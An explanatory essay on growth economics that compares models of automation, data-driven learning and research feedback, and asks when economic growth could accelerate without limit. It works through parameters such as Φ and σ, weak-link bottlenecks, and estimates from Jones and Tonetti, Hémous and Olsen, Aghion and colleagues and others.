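The economy passes through three phases. In the first, wages are low, and replacing workers saves so little that few firms try. Growth comes from new products, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. The wages of educated workers and other workers rise at about the same rate, and the labour share is roughly constant. In the second phase, wages have risen enough to make automation research profitable, and the automated share of products climbs. The labour share falls, and educated workers' wages grow faster than those of other workers, which fall for a time under some parameter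 values. In the third phase, firms automate old products about as fast as unautomated new ones appear, so the automated share settles below 100%, and growth and the labour share are stable again.

The first phase is designed to look like ordinary growth. Hémous and Olsen prove that for any period, however long, an economy that starts with few enough products stays arbitrarily close throughout to one in which automation is impossible. An observer could not tell from that economy's growth rate that a change was coming.

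The second phase need not show up in GDP growth either. In an extended version of the model fitted to US data for 1963 to 2012, the automated share of products rises from 2.5% to 20% in 1986 and 64% in 2012, and then continues toward 92%. Productivity growth does not accelerate during this rise, and the model's GDP growth slows after 2012. The change appears in the distribution of income instead. In the data, the wage advantage of college-educated workers grew by 33% between 1963 and 2012, and a version of the model with a constant automated share could not reproduce the timing of that increase.

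These shares are not comparable with Jones and Tonetti's. Hémous and Olsen infer the share of products for which machines can replace less educated workers, using wages, productivity, income shares and the stock of equipment rather than lists of tasks. So their low starting point does not mean that American factories had hardly any machines in 1963.

Some direct evidence supports the wage mechanism. Hémous and Olsen cite Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2019), who used data on firms in several countries and found that higher wages for less educated workers led to more automation patents in machinery but not to more patents of other kinds. The fitted model also needs a second force, in which each automated product makes the next one easier to automate. Without this spillover, the model could not match the sharp rise in automation after 1980 that the income data seem to require. The spillover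 is a form of automation feeding itself, but Hémous and Olsen chose its strength to fit the trends, and nobody has measured it separately.

Even with this spillover, growth doesn't take off, because automation competes with invention for the same researchers. When firms assign more of them to automation, fewer create new products. A new product also earns very little compared with its development cost until somebody automates it, which discourages invention. But automation also makes each new product add more to output, so the net effect could raise or lower growth.

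Hémous and Olsen's model differs from Jones and Tonetti's mainly in what research requires. In Jones and Tonetti's model, extra output funds extra research, but in Hémous and Olsen's, research requires educated people, whose number does not depend on output, so extra output does not lead to more ideas. Hémous and Olsen's model also has no weak links, since its fitted elasticity of substitution between products is 5.9. Growth does not accelerate even without them, so weak links are not the only thing that can hold it back.

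### Data as the engine

A loop can do without a research sector if production itself generates what machines need in order to improve. In *Data-Driven Automation* (version of 10 June 2026), this is data. Every unit of a task adds to the data on that task, whether a worker or a machine produces it, and data never lose their value. A machine's productivity at task i is

M(i) = fᵢ·Dᵢ^η,

where Dᵢ is the accumulated data, fᵢ measures how useful data are for that task, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. At η = 0.2, the value in most of the simulations, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%. Workers never improve. By doing a task, they generate the data that eventually make a machine cheaper at it, so in the paper's words labour "trains its own replacement".

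The formula comes from machine learning research, which has found that language models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. To apply it to the economy, Farboodi, Koh and Xia make what they call a substantial assumption, that productivity at a task rises in proportion to a power of one over the error rate. Self-driving cars, which collect data as they drive, fit the model fairly well. For tasks that machines cannot yet do at all, companies often hire experts specifically to produce training data, which the main model leaves out.

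With a fixed stock of capital, the loop is weak. If tasks are essential, machines eventually do nearly all of them, but the share left to people ends up falling only as time raised to the power −η/(1−η). At η = 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so halving the human share in this late stage takes 15 times as long as the time already passed. Earlier, while the economy's initial data still outweigh the data it has added, machines take over roughly the same number of tasks every year. In one simulation, the slowdown begins once machines do about 95% of the tasks.

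That early phase is the most like ordinary growth, because automation advances steadily and people still do much of the work. But the resemblance is only in the general pattern, since the model has no population growth and no technical progress apart from data, and nobody has fitted it to the US growth rate of 2%.

Uneven data can produce another quiet phase. *Data-Driven Automation* describes an economy with a data-rich core, such as software, and a periphery, which is everything else. At first only the core automates. The periphery follows once enough useful data have reached it. A core that learns faster from its own data can delay this by attracting the capital that the periphery would need, but by the paper's formula this happens only if σ is above 1. If every task is essential, a more productive core instead makes the periphery easier to automate by lowering the cost of capital relative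 to wages.

The results change completely when households can save and add to the capital stock. Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, at which machines also do all the tasks. Economists call such a date a singularity. The reason is clearest in an economy that already runs almost entirely on machines. Let A be output per unit of capital, s the share of output that people invest, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Output then grows at a rate of at least

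s·A − δ.

With s at 20% and δ at 5%, an A of 0.35 gives 2% growth, and doubling A to 0.70 raises growth to 9%. More output generates more data, which raises A. Capital then grows faster and produces still more output. Diminishing returns to data slow this process but never stop it, because the capital stock also grows.

William Nordhaus derived a similar singularity in 2021 by assuming that capital and labour were easy to substitute and that capital's productivity rose exponentially by itself. The new proof makes neither assumption and holds even when σ is below 1 and returns to data diminish steeply, so weak links alone cannot rule out explosive growth.

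The proof instead assumes that every fᵢ is above some positive minimum and that productivity has no ceiling, so enough data will make machines cheaper than people at any task. Growth also explodes in a closely similar case of Jones and Tonetti's model, where f̄ is above zero. The argument would fail if even a few essential tasks depended on something that data could not supply, such as the human contact that customers want. The proof also counts a machine's own output as new data, which is doubtful for tasks where nobody checks whether the machine got them right.

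The result also gives no date. The finite time could be forty years or forty thousand, depending on how much data each task yields and how much a machine learns from that data. *Data-Driven Automation* does not estimate either quantity from economic data.

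## What conditions must hold for growth to keep accelerating?

Automation can lead to more automation without making growth accelerate forever. In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether growth keeps accelerating depends first on whether machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task. If machines only approach that point without reaching it, the outcome depends on Φ, the strength of the feedback loop. The values below come from the 29 March 2026 version of their paper.

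### Three long-run outcomes

The constant f̄, which sets how well suited machines are to the hardest task, separates the three cases.

If f̄ is above zero, rising wages eventually make machines cheaper than workers even for the last task. Output is then Y = B·K, where K is the stock of machines and B is their productivity. If B were constant, the economy would grow fast but at a steady rate. Because research keeps raising B, growth keeps accelerating. Accumulating data have a similar effect in *Data-Driven Automation*.

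If f̄ is below zero, people keep some tasks forever, 3% of them in the simulations. The automated tasks become so productive that they stop limiting output, as harvesting did on the two-task farm, and total output approaches Y = A·L, where L is labour and A is its effectiveness. Once automation stops, workers can no longer concentrate on fewer tasks, so growth falls to the rate at which they get better at the tasks they have left. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year today. Their equations imply that it eventually falls to about 0.2%, below the US growth rate since 1870, because slower economic growth also slows the growth of research spending.

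If f̄ is exactly zero, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti treat this as their baseline.

| | Machines take over every task | People keep 3% of tasks | The human share shrinks towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run capital share | 100% | 0% | about 36% |
| Long-run growth of income per person | explodes | 0.2% a year | 19% a year if Φ is 0.95; explodes if Φ is above 1 |

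The capital share falls to zero in the middle column because machines' work becomes almost free, so all income goes to the people doing the tasks that remain.

### How strong the loop has to be

Φ can be derived in four steps by asking what growth rate the baseline economy could sustain forever. Let g be the growth rate of income per person, g_Q the growth rate of the stock of ideas, n the growth rate of the population, and x the automation rate.

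On a path with constant income shares, income per person grows as fast as the effectiveness of labour. People get better at their tasks as ideas accumulate, and they also concentrate on fewer tasks:

g = θℓ·g_Q + x/(1−σ).

The automation rate depends on how fast machines' cost advantage grows. Machines gain on people at the rate (θₖ−θℓ)·g_Q. Wages rise relative to the cost of capital as fast as capital per worker, which on this path grows at the same rate g. Because the remaining tasks get steadily harder for machines, the automation rate is only a fraction 1/μ of the total:

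x = [(θₖ−θℓ)·g_Q + g]/μ.

Jones and Tonetti prove that the capital share settles at s = 1/(μ(1−σ)), as long as μ(1−σ) is above 1. Putting the second equation into the first, and using s, gives

g = [θℓ + θₖ·s/(1−s)]·g_Q.

Better machines raise output in proportion to the capital share s, and the extra output pays for more machines, which multiplies the effect by 1/(1−s).

Finally, ideas grow at a constant rate only if research grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding them. Research is a fixed share of GDP and so grows at g + n, which means that

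g_Q = λ/(1−φ)·(g + n).

Combining the last two equations gives g = Φ·(g + n), or

g = Φ·n/(1−Φ), where Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θℓ + θₖ·s/(1−s)].

This feedback can be treated as a series of rounds. Population growth of 1% a year raises research by 1%, and the resulting ideas raise growth of income per person by Φ percentage points. That income growth raises research again, which adds Φ² points, then Φ³, and so on. If Φ is below 1, the additions shrink and have a finite sum, Φ/(1−Φ). If Φ is above 1, each addition is larger than the last, and growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is exactly 1, growth stays constant when the population is constant and explodes when the population grows.

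In the slower of the two simulations, λ/(1−φ) is one third, s is 0.36, θℓ is 0.5 and θₖ is 4.13. These values make the bracket 2.86, Φ 0.95 and long-run growth 19% a year. At that rate, machines would take on 11% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with about 1.7% in the past, and research spending would grow by 20% a year. In the faster simulation, θₖ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06, so growth explodes.

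Small differences in Φ matter enormously near 1. The table assumes population growth of 1% a year.

| Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 49% |
| above 1 | explodes |

The economy in the first row could grow at the familiar 2% forever. The baseline economy also starts at about 2%, but because its Φ is 0.95, this is far below its long-run growth rate, which it approaches very slowly.

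When Φ is below 1, long-run growth also depends on population growth. If the population is constant, n is zero and so is long-run growth, even at a Φ of 0.98. In this range, automation makes income more responsive to population growth but does not replace it as the ultimate source of growth.

### Two parameters that seem to be swapped

Jones and Tonetti's paper seems to swap the values of μ and μ₀, two constants in the formula for how suitable tasks are for machines. It lists μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93. With σ at 0.3, a μ of 3.46 gives a long-run capital share of 0.41, not the published 0.36. Φ is then 1.13 in the slower simulation, so even that simulation would end in explosive growth. With μ at 3.93, the capital share is 0.36, and Φ is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the other, which all match the published values.

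The capital share in earlier years supports this. The table compares the actual shares with those the model's equations give for each pair of values.

| Year | Actual capital share | μ = 3.93, μ₀ = 3.46 | μ = 3.46, μ₀ = 3.93 (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 35% | 28% | 29% |
| 1975 | 33% | 36% | 40% |
| 2000 | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 37% | 42% |

The 37.1% label on the paper's chart of the simulated capital share matches the middle column. That column is also closer to the data overall, though neither column fits well.

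Replacing the printed value of μ with 3.93 makes the remaining tasks look harder to automate. Machines' cost advantage then has to rise about fifteenfold, rather than elevenfold, to halve the tasks left to people near the end of the list. The predicted automation rate falls from 1.6% to 1.4% a year, further below the measured 1.7%.

The two columns also show how little we can learn about the long run from the historical record. Both curves roughly describe the same seventy years, and the printed pair matches the latest capital share better. Yet one leads to steady growth of 19% a year and the other to infinite income. Few people would expect either outcome literally, but the mathematical boundary between them lies in the middle of the plausible values.

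### Estimating Φ from past growth

Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut that avoids μ and the θ exponents:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total GDP.

The numerator is how fast ideas and automation raised the effectiveness of labour. The denominator is GDP growth because research spending grows with GDP in their model. With people improving by 0.5% a year, x at 1.7% and GDP growth of 3%, Φ is 0.98, which they round to 1. The table changes one assumption at a time.

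| Assumption | Φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, x = 1.7% | 0.98 | 41% |
| x = 1.6% | 0.93 | 13% |
| x = 1.8% | 1.02 | explodes |
| x = 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.30 | explodes |

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on whether the automation rate is above or below 1.75% a year. The language model's estimates for different periods since 1950 range from 1.6% to 1.9%, so they cannot establish which is the case.

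Φ is near 1, rather than the 0.67 that would match steady growth of 2%, because the shortcut's numerator is 2.9% a year, while income per person grew by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti attribute most of the difference to "other" sources that subtracted 0.6 points a year, and they assume that this drag will fade. If the drag instead means that automation freed less labour than they estimate, then x/(1−σ) is too large, and so is Φ.

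### Whether ideas keep getting harder to find

The parameter φ determines how quickly the loop runs into diminishing returns. Its value, −2, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity, the ratio of the growth that research produces to the amount of research behind it. This ratio has fallen in chipmaking, for example, where doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s.

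In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell by 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. It halved every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. To compare fields, they fitted the equation

growth of productivity = constant × (research) × (level of productivity)^(−d),

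where a higher d means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. In the notation used here, d is 1−φ when λ is 1.

| Field | Annual change in research productivity | d |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Soybean yields (two measures) | −7.3% and −4.4% | 6.3 and 3.8 |
| Cotton yields (two measures) | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |

The figure for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of −2.4, close to the −2 that Jones and Tonetti use. For chips, φ would be 0.8. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, but chips improved by 35% a year, so each percentage point of improvement made further progress only slightly harder.

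A value of φ means little by itself, because nobody can count ideas directly. If economists measured the stock of ideas by its cube, the same economy would have a φ of 0 instead of −2 and each θ would be a third as large, but Φ would not change. The important quantity is how much machines and people improve for each 1% of extra research. Machines improve by about 1.4% in the slower simulation and 3.3% in the faster one. For chips, the figure from Bloom and colleagues is about 5%, so the faster simulation in effect assumes that all machines respond to research about two thirds as strongly as chips have.

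Their data also raise a problem for the slower simulation. If research productivity fell by about 5% a year while growth stayed roughly constant, research effort must have grown by about 5% a year. The shortcut for Φ divides by 3%, which assumes that research effort grew only as fast as GDP. Dividing by 5% instead lowers Φ from 0.98 to 0.59 and long-run growth to 1.4%, which would mean a slowdown. On this calculation, past automation relied on a research sector that grew faster than the economy, which cannot continue forever. The correction may be too large, since official figures probably missed much of the inventing done in the 1930s, which would make research seem to have grown faster than it did. But the correction lowers Φ, and it is large compared with the gap between 0.95 and 1.

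Other evidence casts doubt on whether ideas are getting harder to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study that used US Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The study found that the return on an extra dollar of research and development rose sharply. It attributes slow productivity growth to ideas becoming obsolete faster as rivals replace one another's technology. If more research also speeds up obsolescence, the effect on Φ could be much the same as if ideas were getting harder to find, because the loop depends on the productivity that research adds, minus what it makes obsolete. The study is stronger evidence against a φ of −2 if rivalry mostly moves profits between firms, since the knowledge behind a displaced product is still available to everyone.

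Why ideas have become harder to find also matters. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that scientists have to learn more and more before contributing anything new. An AI system might escape this limit if it could absorb far more existing knowledge than any person can. The other reason is that researchers find the easy ideas first, which leaves fewer for later researchers, however capable they are. A φ estimated from human research combines both effects, so it could be too pessimistic for automated research, by an amount nobody has measured.

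### When machines can make up for people

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, income becomes infinite at a finite date.

In their Type I example, the production of all goods is automated while ideas arrive at a fixed rate. Output per unit of capital, A, then rises steadily, and output grows at g_A + s·A − δ, where g_A is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If g_A is 2%, s is 20%, δ is 5% and A starts at 0.35, growth starts at 4% a year and reaches 11% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and 25% after 70 years. Growth never becomes infinite because the extra output does not make ideas arrive faster. In the fully automated case of Jones and Tonetti, extra output does speed up ideas, so full automation produces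 a Type II explosion.

Automating research but not goods production does not always cause explosive growth. In the second example, machines do all the research and people make all the goods. A Type II explosion then requires φ to be above zero, so that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. At a φ of −2, there is no explosion. New ideas make workers more productive, which allows more machines to be built, but each doubling of the idea stock makes the next idea so much harder to find that the extra machines cannot compensate.

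Their third example allows partial automation in both places. Let a be the automated share of tasks in making goods and b the automated share in research, and suppose that 1% more ideas raises output by 1%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, income becomes infinite at a finite date when

b / [(1−a)·(1−φ)] > 1.

The published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected, and the result stands.

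In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive the same condition in a model where machines gradually become able to do more complex tasks. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task people can do. The table shows the automated share of research above which growth keeps accelerating.

| Automated share in making goods | Share of research needed if φ = −2 | Share of research needed if φ = 0 |
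|---|---|---|
| 50% | impossible | 50% |
| 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% |

As the automated share of goods production approaches 100%, almost any amount of automated research is enough for growth to keep accelerating, however hard ideas are to find. Korinek and Suh highlight this result, and Jones and Tonetti's fully automated case is consistent with it.

The disagreement is about economies in which people still do some of the work. One estimate is that machines already do 81% of the tasks in the United States. If an elasticity of 1 were realistic, the condition would therefore already hold there. With a and b both at 0.81 and φ at −2, the left side is 1.4, and income would be heading toward infinity. But an elasticity of 1 also implies that capital receives 81% of income, and its actual share is 42%. Setting both a and b to 0.42 lowers the left side to 0.24, and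 the condition fails. Whether it holds for the same economy thus depends on whether a and b are measured by tasks or by income.

The two conditions are still closely related. If ideas improved people and machines equally (θₖ = θℓ = θ), the formula for Φ would reduce to λθ/[(1−φ)·(1−s)], which has the same form as the condition above, with the capital share s in place of the automated share a. When σ is 1, s equals a, so automation strengthens the loop directly. When σ is 0.3, s stays near 36% even as a approaches 100%. Reinvestment in machines then turns each extra dollar of output into about $1.60 in total, compared with $10 when σ is 1 and a is 90%.

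Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves itself at cognitive tasks. If each improvement speeds up the next by enough, the AI's intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date in their equations. For output to become infinite too, either physical tasks must not be essential, or the AI must also be able to speed up innovation in physical work without limit. They consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, so their example depends on the second condition.

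### How fast automation must go when every task is essential

With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that automating any fixed fraction of tasks, even 99%, cannot make growth explode, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit output. In the baseline case of Jones and Tonetti, growth can explode even though machines never take over the last task, because the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking. Whether growth explodes then depends on how fast that share shrinks.

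A constant automation rate produces steady growth, so growth that keeps accelerating would take an automation rate that keeps rising. In the main model of Korinek and Suh, σ is 0.5 and automation is the only technical progress. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. The growth rate is x/(1−σ), where x is the automation rate, so steady growth of 10% would take an automation rate of 5%.

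Growth in their model also has a ceiling. When machines take over every task within 20 years, growth rises to 18% a year and stays there. Machines then produce everything, including more machines, but they never get better at any task, so growth depends on how fast capital accumulates. In Jones and Tonetti's fully automated economy, growth accelerates without limit under the same conditions only because research keeps improving the machines.

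The same is true of research tasks. Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year while people make the goods. Productivity then grows at

(x/(1−σ) + n)/(1−φ),

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Automation acts like a faster-growing supply of researchers, which raises the growth rate but leaves it constant. The formula assumes that machines for research stay plentiful. At a φ of −2 and with n at 1%, that holds only for automation rates up to about 0.35% a year. Beyond this, research runs short of machines, because people are still making all the goods that could become machines, and growth can't rise above 0.5% a year. Automating research quickly therefore achieves little in this setting unless the rest of the economy automates too.

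In the baseline model of Jones and Tonetti, faster growth raises the automation rate, so the model doesn't need to assume a rising rate. From the second step of the derivation, each extra percentage point of income growth adds 1/μ, or about a quarter of a point, to the automation rate directly through higher wages. It adds roughly another third of a point once the extra research has improved the machines. Φ measures whether this feedback is enough for growth to keep rising forever.

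Growth could keep accelerating more easily if the curve of task difficulty were flatter. If μ were below 1/(1−σ), which is 1.43 at a σ of 0.3, machines would take over the hard tasks so quickly that the capital share would approach 100%, and growth would explode even though people would always keep some work. The best-fitting values of μ are 3.5 to 3.9, far above that threshold. But they describe tasks that machines took over between 1950 and 2023, while the condition applies to the tasks that remain.

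Even a fully automated economy would need inputs it cannot produce, such as land and minerals. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that receives 10% of income. Without new ideas, growth then stops, because each additional machine has less of the fixed input to work with. With new ideas, the outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace the fixed one. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, as they assume, the fixed input acts like a tenth of production that nobody can automate, so a can't exceed 90%. At that limit, by the table above, growth could still explode once machines did more than 30% of research, even at a φ of −2. If the elasticity is below 1, output can grow only as fast as ideas reduce the amount of the fixed input needed per unit of output.

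## Why does automating much of the economy raise output so little at first?

When every task is essential, perfectly automating some tasks raises output only until the others limit it. On the two-task farm with σ at 0.5, unlimited harvesting could at most double output. Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) derive a general formula for this limit that uses only σ and the automated tasks' share of total costs.

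### The weak-link formula

Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Machines become infinitely productive at one group, and nothing changes in the other. Let V be the output of the automated group, U the output of the unchanged group, and a and b their weights. Total output Y then follows from

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a·U^((σ−1)/σ) + b·V^((σ−1)/σ).

In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the total equals its group's share of costs. If the automated tasks account for a share s of costs today, the second term is a fraction s of the total and the first is 1−s.

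With σ below 1, the exponent is negative: −1 when σ is 0.5, and −7/3 when σ is 0.3. As V grows without limit, its term therefore shrinks to zero, and only the first term remains. New output Y′ satisfies

Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s)·Y^((σ−1)/σ),

which gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of costs | Output at σ = 0.3 (before = 1) | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
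|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything machines did in 2023 | 42% | 1.26 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good software would make the country about 1% richer at a σ of 0.3. Ten times as much software would already bring 99% of that gain, so the assumption of infinite productivity hardly matters. Software's 2% share is rough because it comes from the official category for publishing, which leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers, but doubling the share would raise the gain to only about 2%.

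The second row covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They report a gain of 18%, though the formula gives 19%.

The third row uses the capital share of 42% as the cost share. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, yet making them infinitely good at those tasks would raise output by only about a quarter. The formula depends on the tasks' share of costs, which can differ greatly from their share of the task list.

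Jones and Tonetti apply the calculation in the last row to an economy in which people still do 5% of the tasks. Even if everything else were free, output would be less than four times as high. Their examples of work that people may still do for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's summer 2026 essay also gives a figure of 19%, but there cognitive labour makes up 50% of inputs. With s at 50%, the formula gives 35% if σ is 0.3 and 19% if σ is 0.2, so the essay probably uses 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor quoted in July.

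### What happens as σ approaches 1

The exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Infinite software raises output by 20% when σ is 0.9 and more than sevenfold when σ is 0.99. When σ is exactly 1, infinite productivity at a single task makes total output infinite. The formula no longer applies in that case because its derivation requires the automated term to shrink to zero.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that σ is below 1, because at a σ of 1 infinite software would make people infinitely rich, which surely wouldn't happen. This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had infinite software. At a σ of 1, a millionfold increase in software would raise output by about 32%, which is large but not absurd, so choosing between 1 and lower values requires data.

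### Where the freed workers go

The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. That is reasonable for software, but making all cognitive work free would leave half the workforce with nothing to do. If these people moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the workers already there, labour on those tasks would double. The formula then gives an output gain of 48% instead of 19%.

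The extra income would also pay for more machines. Halving the number of tasks that need humans multiplies effective labour by 2.7, and if the capital stock eventually grew in proportion to output, output would rise to 2.7 times its original level too. But many office workers would not do well as electricians, and accumulating that much capital takes decades. The 19% figure is the gain before the economy makes these adjustments.

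Even the smaller gain, 19%, would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, nearly doubling the usual 2%. Over thirty years it would add 0.6 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between decades. In the 15 January 2026 version of their paper, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti pointed out that their 50% gain would add more than two points a year even over two decades.

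### Why most of the gain comes late

Each weak link that machines remove makes removing the next one more valuable. Suppose production consists of ten tasks with equal costs and σ is 0.3. Making the first task free raises output by 5%. All spending then goes to the other nine, so each accounts for a ninth of costs instead of a tenth. When only two tasks are left, each accounts for half of all costs, and making one of them free raises output by 35%.

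In general, each halving of the remaining costs raises output by 35%. Removing the first half of today's costs therefore has the same proportional effect as removing the next quarter, or the eighth after that. The gains in dollars keep growing because each 35% applies to a larger economy, but the growth rate rises only if the halvings come faster and faster.

In his slides of 1 May 2026, Jones observes that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links have equal costs and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. Strengthening the first link adds 2% of original output, the eighteenth adds 43%, and the nineteenth adds 93%, while output has no limit once the twentieth is also infinitely strong.

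Something similar can happen inside a single firm. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study production in which one poor step can spoil the rest. They follow a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may need to automate several tasks together even if the machines improve smoothly.

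Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it increases the value of the bottleneck tasks they still do. Jones gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans is only part of the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more.

Handing work back and forth between people and machines can delay the gains further. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, and AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one automated chain. In their model, productivity rises unevenly as the AI improves. A small improvement can raise productivity a lot if it connects steps that people previously had to do or supervise separately.

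### The income that goes to computers

Computing is the nearest real example of something essential becoming almost free. Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) find that information technology's share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power kept growing rapidly.

The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected when σ is below 1. The same happened with harvesting on the two-task farm. Jones and Tonetti suggest that we may learn a lot about the effects of AI from this pattern.

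The evidence supports a σ below 1 more clearly than it supports 0.3. If the tasks that computers do had stayed the same and σ had been 0.3, a tenfold increase in computing relative to output would have reduced the share from 4.3% to about 0.02%. It actually fell only to 3.0%. If computing grew a hundredfold relative to output after 2000, that fall would imply a σ of about 0.93 with a fixed set of tasks.

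However, computers also took over more tasks, which raised their share of income, while falling computer prices lowered it. A low σ fits the data if the new uses offset most of the price effect, but we can't tell from the income share alone how large each effect was.

The official data behind the series cover information processing equipment, so they may miss a shift in spending from hardware to software. They date from December 2024, too early to include most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

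### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti cite no study that directly measures σ between tasks. They rely instead on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which describes how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 at which weak links disappear, but three problems had inflated it. Some results were more likely to be published than others, some studies relied on differences between countries, and some left out the equation that links the amount of capital to its return. Correcting for these problems lowers the average to 0.3.

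The two other estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are somewhat higher. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, found elasticities between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young's 2025 study found about 0.4 to 0.5. In January, Jones and Tonetti cited Gechert and colleagues as evidence that typical estimates are around 0.5, but in March they cited the same work for a mean of 0.3.

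All these figures are upper bounds on σ because they combine two responses to higher wages. Firms change how much of each task they use, which depends on σ, and switch tasks from workers to machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. With σ at 0.3 and no switching, capital per worker rises by about 3%. If switching brings the increase to 6%, an economist who sees only total capital and labour will estimate an elasticity of 0.6.

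In Jones and Tonetti's own model, the difference is even larger. Once machines do most tasks, the capital share barely changes however much wages rise, so the elasticity between capital and labour is about 1 after firms have finished switching. The average of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues fits this model only if most studies measured the response before firms had done much switching. If the studies measured the full response, σ must be below 0.3, and tasks must be harder to switch than the model assumes.

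The remaining range is wide. If no workers move, making cognitive work infinitely productive raises output by 5% when σ is 0.1 and by 158% when σ is 0.7. The evidence favours the lower half of that range because the higher estimates include some switching.

### Whether past estimates apply to AI

σ describes how tasks fit together, whoever does them. A new building needs both a design and wiring, whether an architect or an AI system draws the plans. In this respect, an estimate from the age of tractors and mainframes could still be valid.

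But past estimates come from fairly modest changes in relative costs. If design and planning became almost free, builders could use far more of both to reduce the scarce work a job requires. For example, they could plan every cable so precisely that the job needed half as many electricians. No one knows whether firms could do this throughout the economy. Also, σ makes human work a limit on growth only while people still do the slowest tasks, as Bayesian Investor argues against Jones.

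Training an AI model to recognise faulty parts costs the same whether a factory inspects a thousand parts or a billion, so AI is cheapest for tasks that firms do on a large scale. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build these fixed costs into a task model and apply it to computer vision. They derive the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI from the model instead of assuming a value.

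The elasticity between labour and AI could be above 1 even if σ is 0.3, because it also includes the switching of tasks from workers to AI. Firms could then replace workers quickly in some tasks while the remaining tasks still limit total output. But this elasticity depends on firms' choices and may change as AI spreads, which is a reason not to treat one historical average as a constant.

### The same limit inside research

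New ideas can improve every task, but research has essential tasks of its own, so automating it may not avoid weak links. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), applies a similar argument about cost shares to the production of ideas. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the paper, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

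Under the weak-link formula, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for half the cost of research, research output would rise by 35% with a σ of 0.3 and double with a σ of 0.5. In Jones and Tonetti's idea production function, where ideas get harder to find, a permanent 35% increase in effective research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 10%, not counting any feedback from higher output.

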